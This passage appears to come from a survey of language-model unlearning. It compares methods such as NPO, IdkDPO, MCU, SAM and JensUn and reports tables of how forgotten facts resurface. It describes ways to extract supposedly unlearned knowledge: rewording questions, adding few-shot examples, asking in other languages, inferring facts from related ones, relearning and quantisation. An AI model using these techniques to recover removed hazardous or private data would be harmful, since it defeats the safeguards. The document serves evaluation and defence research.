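Singh and colleagues also tested how much the score depends on the wording. They made Phi-3-Mini forget ten public figures from RWKU and then asked each question in nine further wordings. They asked every version twice, once alone and once after three unrelated questions with their answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and a fact counted as forgotten only if every attempt to elicit it failed.

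| | One wording | Any wording | Any wording, with or without the three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1% | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0% | 11.5% | 22.1% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 42.0% | 50.4% |

NPO's accuracy doubles, so a test with only one wording would have missed half of the correct answers the model could still give. IdkNLL had barely worked, with an accuracy of 74.8% by the strictest measure.

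The original model also benefits from the extra attempts. It fails 38.9% of the questions in their first wording, but answers 45% of those in at least one other wording. The NPO model fails 75.6% and recovers 34% of those. Rewording therefore recovers answers from both models, but these figures don't show that forgetting through NPO depends more on wording than knowledge from ordinary training does. The order in which a model learned its data can also affect whether unlearning spreads to paraphrases.

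Lu and colleagues found almost no leakage when they reworded TOFU's questions. For NPO, word overlap with the original answers was 0.29 on the original questions and 0.23 on the reworded ones. Their test averages overlap across questions, so it is much less sensitive than one that looks for any successful attempt. Rewording cut even the original model's overlap from 0.91 to 0.52.

Examples in the prompt can matter more than its wording. In the Enron experiment, the model trained with IdkDPO revealed none of the details when Chen and colleagues asked directly, but 30.6% of them when the prompt included a few worked examples. The original model revealed 29.9% under the same conditions, so the examples completely undid the refusal training. The model trained with NPO stayed at 0.2%. On TOFU the pattern reversed, with 0% for IdkDPO and 17.9% for NPO.

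### Other languages

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* extends TOFU to Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B the invented authors in one language, used IdkDPO to remove two of them in the same or another language, and then asked about those two in all five. A separate model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. These are average scores over five choices of authors, with questions in the language in which the model had learned the facts:

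| Taught in | Unlearned in | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93 | 3 |
| English | German | 93 | 76 |
| English | Chinese | 93 | 86 |
| German | English | 90 | 49 |
| Turkish | English | 99 | 44 |
| Chinese | English | 82 | 82 |

Unlearning worked well only in the language of the original training data. The effect carried over best between languages that share a script, and unlearning in English had no effect, on average, on facts learned in Chinese. A developer whose training data cover a person in several languages can't rely on unlearning in English alone.

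The Turkish result is surprising because that model scored only 11 on the English questions before unlearning, yet training it to refuse them cut its Turkish score by 55 points. The researchers think that questions in different languages lead to a shared internal representation, which the model has trouble expressing in a language it hasn't practised. The English-taught model's score on German questions rose by 61 points when they told it to answer in English, which supports this explanation.

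The English-taught model scored between 10 and 15 in the other four languages before unlearning in English, and between 4 and 10 afterwards. It scored so low to begin with that the later scores are almost useless for judging whether the facts are gone. A better test would be to ask in one language and let the model answer in the language of its training data. The researchers also restored much of the forgotten knowledge without retraining, which suggests that IdkDPO had suppressed it in all five languages.

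### Inference from related facts

A model might forget a fact and still hold other facts that imply it. In a Harry Potter example from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

To test for this, they extracted the relations between characters from the novels and linked them into a graph. They turned each relation into a multiple-choice question with "Unknown" as an option, and kept only those the model knew. A judge model then checked which chains of facts imply the target. The confidence of a chain is the lowest confidence among its facts, because the inference needs all of them. Deep unlearning, by their definition, requires low confidence in the target and in every chain that supports it.

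Suppose that the threshold is 0.3 and that unlearning cuts confidence in the sibling relation to 0.05. Suppose also that the model's confidence in the remaining facts is:

| Parent | Ron's parent | Ginny's parent | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Molly | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model passes the direct test, but both chains are far above the threshold. The DUMIC method looks for the set of facts that breaks every chain and in which the model has the least total confidence. Here it would also remove both facts about Ginny's parents, because their total confidence is 1.70, compared with 1.80 for the facts about Ron's parents.

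In experiments with two models of about 30 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that when only the target facts were removed, they could still be reliably inferred from what remained. The deep unlearning criterion measures whether a model still holds the premises, but a model that holds them may not combine them when asked. A model can also fail the test without differing from one retrained without the forget set. If the forget set contains only the sibling relation, the retrained model would still learn who the parents are and could infer that the two people are siblings. Deep unlearning is therefore a stricter goal than matching the retrained model, and it requires deleting facts outside the forget set.

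### Why relearning can be so fast

Xiao and colleagues attribute the speed of relearning to the geometry of the model's internal activations, which in Llama-3.1-8B are lists of 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary across the texts in a forget set and ranks them by how much variation each accounts for. A few dominant directions account for most of it. In their account, these directions carry what many texts have in common, such as topic and grammar, while the many minor directions carry details of individual texts.

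They recorded the activations before unlearning (h_o), after unlearning (h_u) and after relearning (h_r). For each direction v, they calculated

recovery = ((h_u − h_r) · v) / ((h_u − h_o) · v)

A recovery of 1 means relearning completely reversed the change in a direction. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor directions. The pattern was similar for other unlearning losses.

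In a simplified model of training, they derive how recovery depends on a direction's variance σ² and the number of relearning steps T, where c is a constant:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

If relearning has reversed 99% of the change in one direction, the formula implies that it has reversed only about 4.5% of the change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Examples from the same topic all push the model the same way along the dominant directions, but they push in different ways along the minor ones and largely cancel out.

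The derivation assumes that small weight changes have proportional effects and that the relearning data share their dominant directions with the forget set. The second assumption is reasonable when the relearning data are part of the forget set. It is less obvious for general questions about geography and sports, though training on these also brought forgotten facts back. Short factual questions may have enough in common for the explanation to apply.

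### Methods built to resist relearning

**Minor Component Unlearning (MCU)** follows from this explanation. Before computing the forget loss, it removes the average activation and the dominant directions v₁, v₂, … from the activation h:

h′ = h − Σ (h · v) × v, summed over the removed directions

The loss then acts mainly on the minor directions. MCU works with losses defined on activations, such as RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the MLP layers to be at right angles to their original values. MCU can't simply be added to NPO or DPO, because their losses depend on output probabilities.

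Xiao and colleagues also combined it with an earlier method, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradient updates. The table below shows results for public facts about the dates of twentieth-century events. The last column gives the model's accuracy on a fifth of the facts after it relearned the other four fifths.

| | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – |
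| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.0% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% |

CIR provides most of the gain. MCU alone adds 2 points here, and 9 when added only to RMU. To check whether the choice of directions matters, the researchers removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead of the dominant ones. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with the dominant directions removed, 36.9% with the middle-ranked ones and 37.6% with random ones. This is modest but direct support for their explanation. They did not test MCU against quantisation or against prompts designed to extract the answers.

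**Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** looks for weights where the forget loss stays low even after a small change. Relearning and rounding both change the weights slightly, so a model in the middle of a wide low-loss region should be harder to push back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) proposed it for this purpose in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. For a change δ no larger than a radius ρ, the aim is to

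minimise, over the weights w, the maximum of forget loss(w + δ)

At each step, training first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the weights it started from, which roughly doubles the computation.

Rival researchers report disappointing results for NPO with SAM. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 57.1% with NPO alone and 57.7% with SAM added. On WMDP's biology questions, adding SAM lowered accuracy after relearning from 66.7% to 61.9%, close to the original model's 64.0%. Singh and colleagues saw accuracy on their historical facts rise from 15% to 58% after relearning, but they say they couldn't get the method to work well on this data. SAM did much better when combined with MLP Breaking and CIR. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was then only 28.5% after relearning,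 compared with 31.6% when MCU replaced SAM. SAM's effectiveness may therefore depend heavily on the loss it is used with.

**JensUn**, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, is a form of relabelling with a different loss. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer, and replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far two distributions P and Q are from their average M:

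JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

Unlike cross-entropy, it can't exceed ln 2. The retain loss uses the same divergence to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's.

The two losses differ most at the start. If q is the current probability of the refusal token, the total size of the gradient on the logits is 2(1 − q) for cross-entropy and q(1 − q) × ln((1 + q)/q) for the new loss:

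| Probability of the refusal token | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

An ordinary model gives the refusal a very low probability, so cross-entropy makes its largest updates immediately, while the retain loss is still at its minimum and can't offset them. JensUn makes smaller updates at first and does less damage. A judge preferred its replies to the original model's 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the cross-entropy version, where 50% would mean no difference.

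| | Accuracy after unlearning | After training on general facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 200 steps | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Cross-entropy, 400 steps | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The retain set here has 400 questions about related events, such as other volcanic eruptions. The shorter JensUn run fails this test, but a run twice as long passes. More steps don't help the cross-entropy version, so training length is only part of the explanation. The gradient argument explains why the model stays usable during a long run, but not why the facts should be harder to recover.

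After the longer run, accuracy also stayed at 0% when the model was quantised to 8 and 4 bits. In a harder test, the model was retrained on the forgotten answers for two of the five topics. It then answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000, so retraining still recovered some of the facts. JensUn was also less effective when there was more to unlearn. On RWKU, accuracy by the strictest measure was 6.1% after unlearning 10 people and 16.9% after unlearning 20, with the same settings.

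Singh and colleagues give no relearning figures for plain NPO or SimNPO, so it is unclear how much of JensUn's advantage would remain against a well-tuned preference method. Refusals also spread slightly to related questions that the model should still answer. Refusals or repeated fragments of one made up 4.2% of replies to these questions, and 9.0% of replies to those closest to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.
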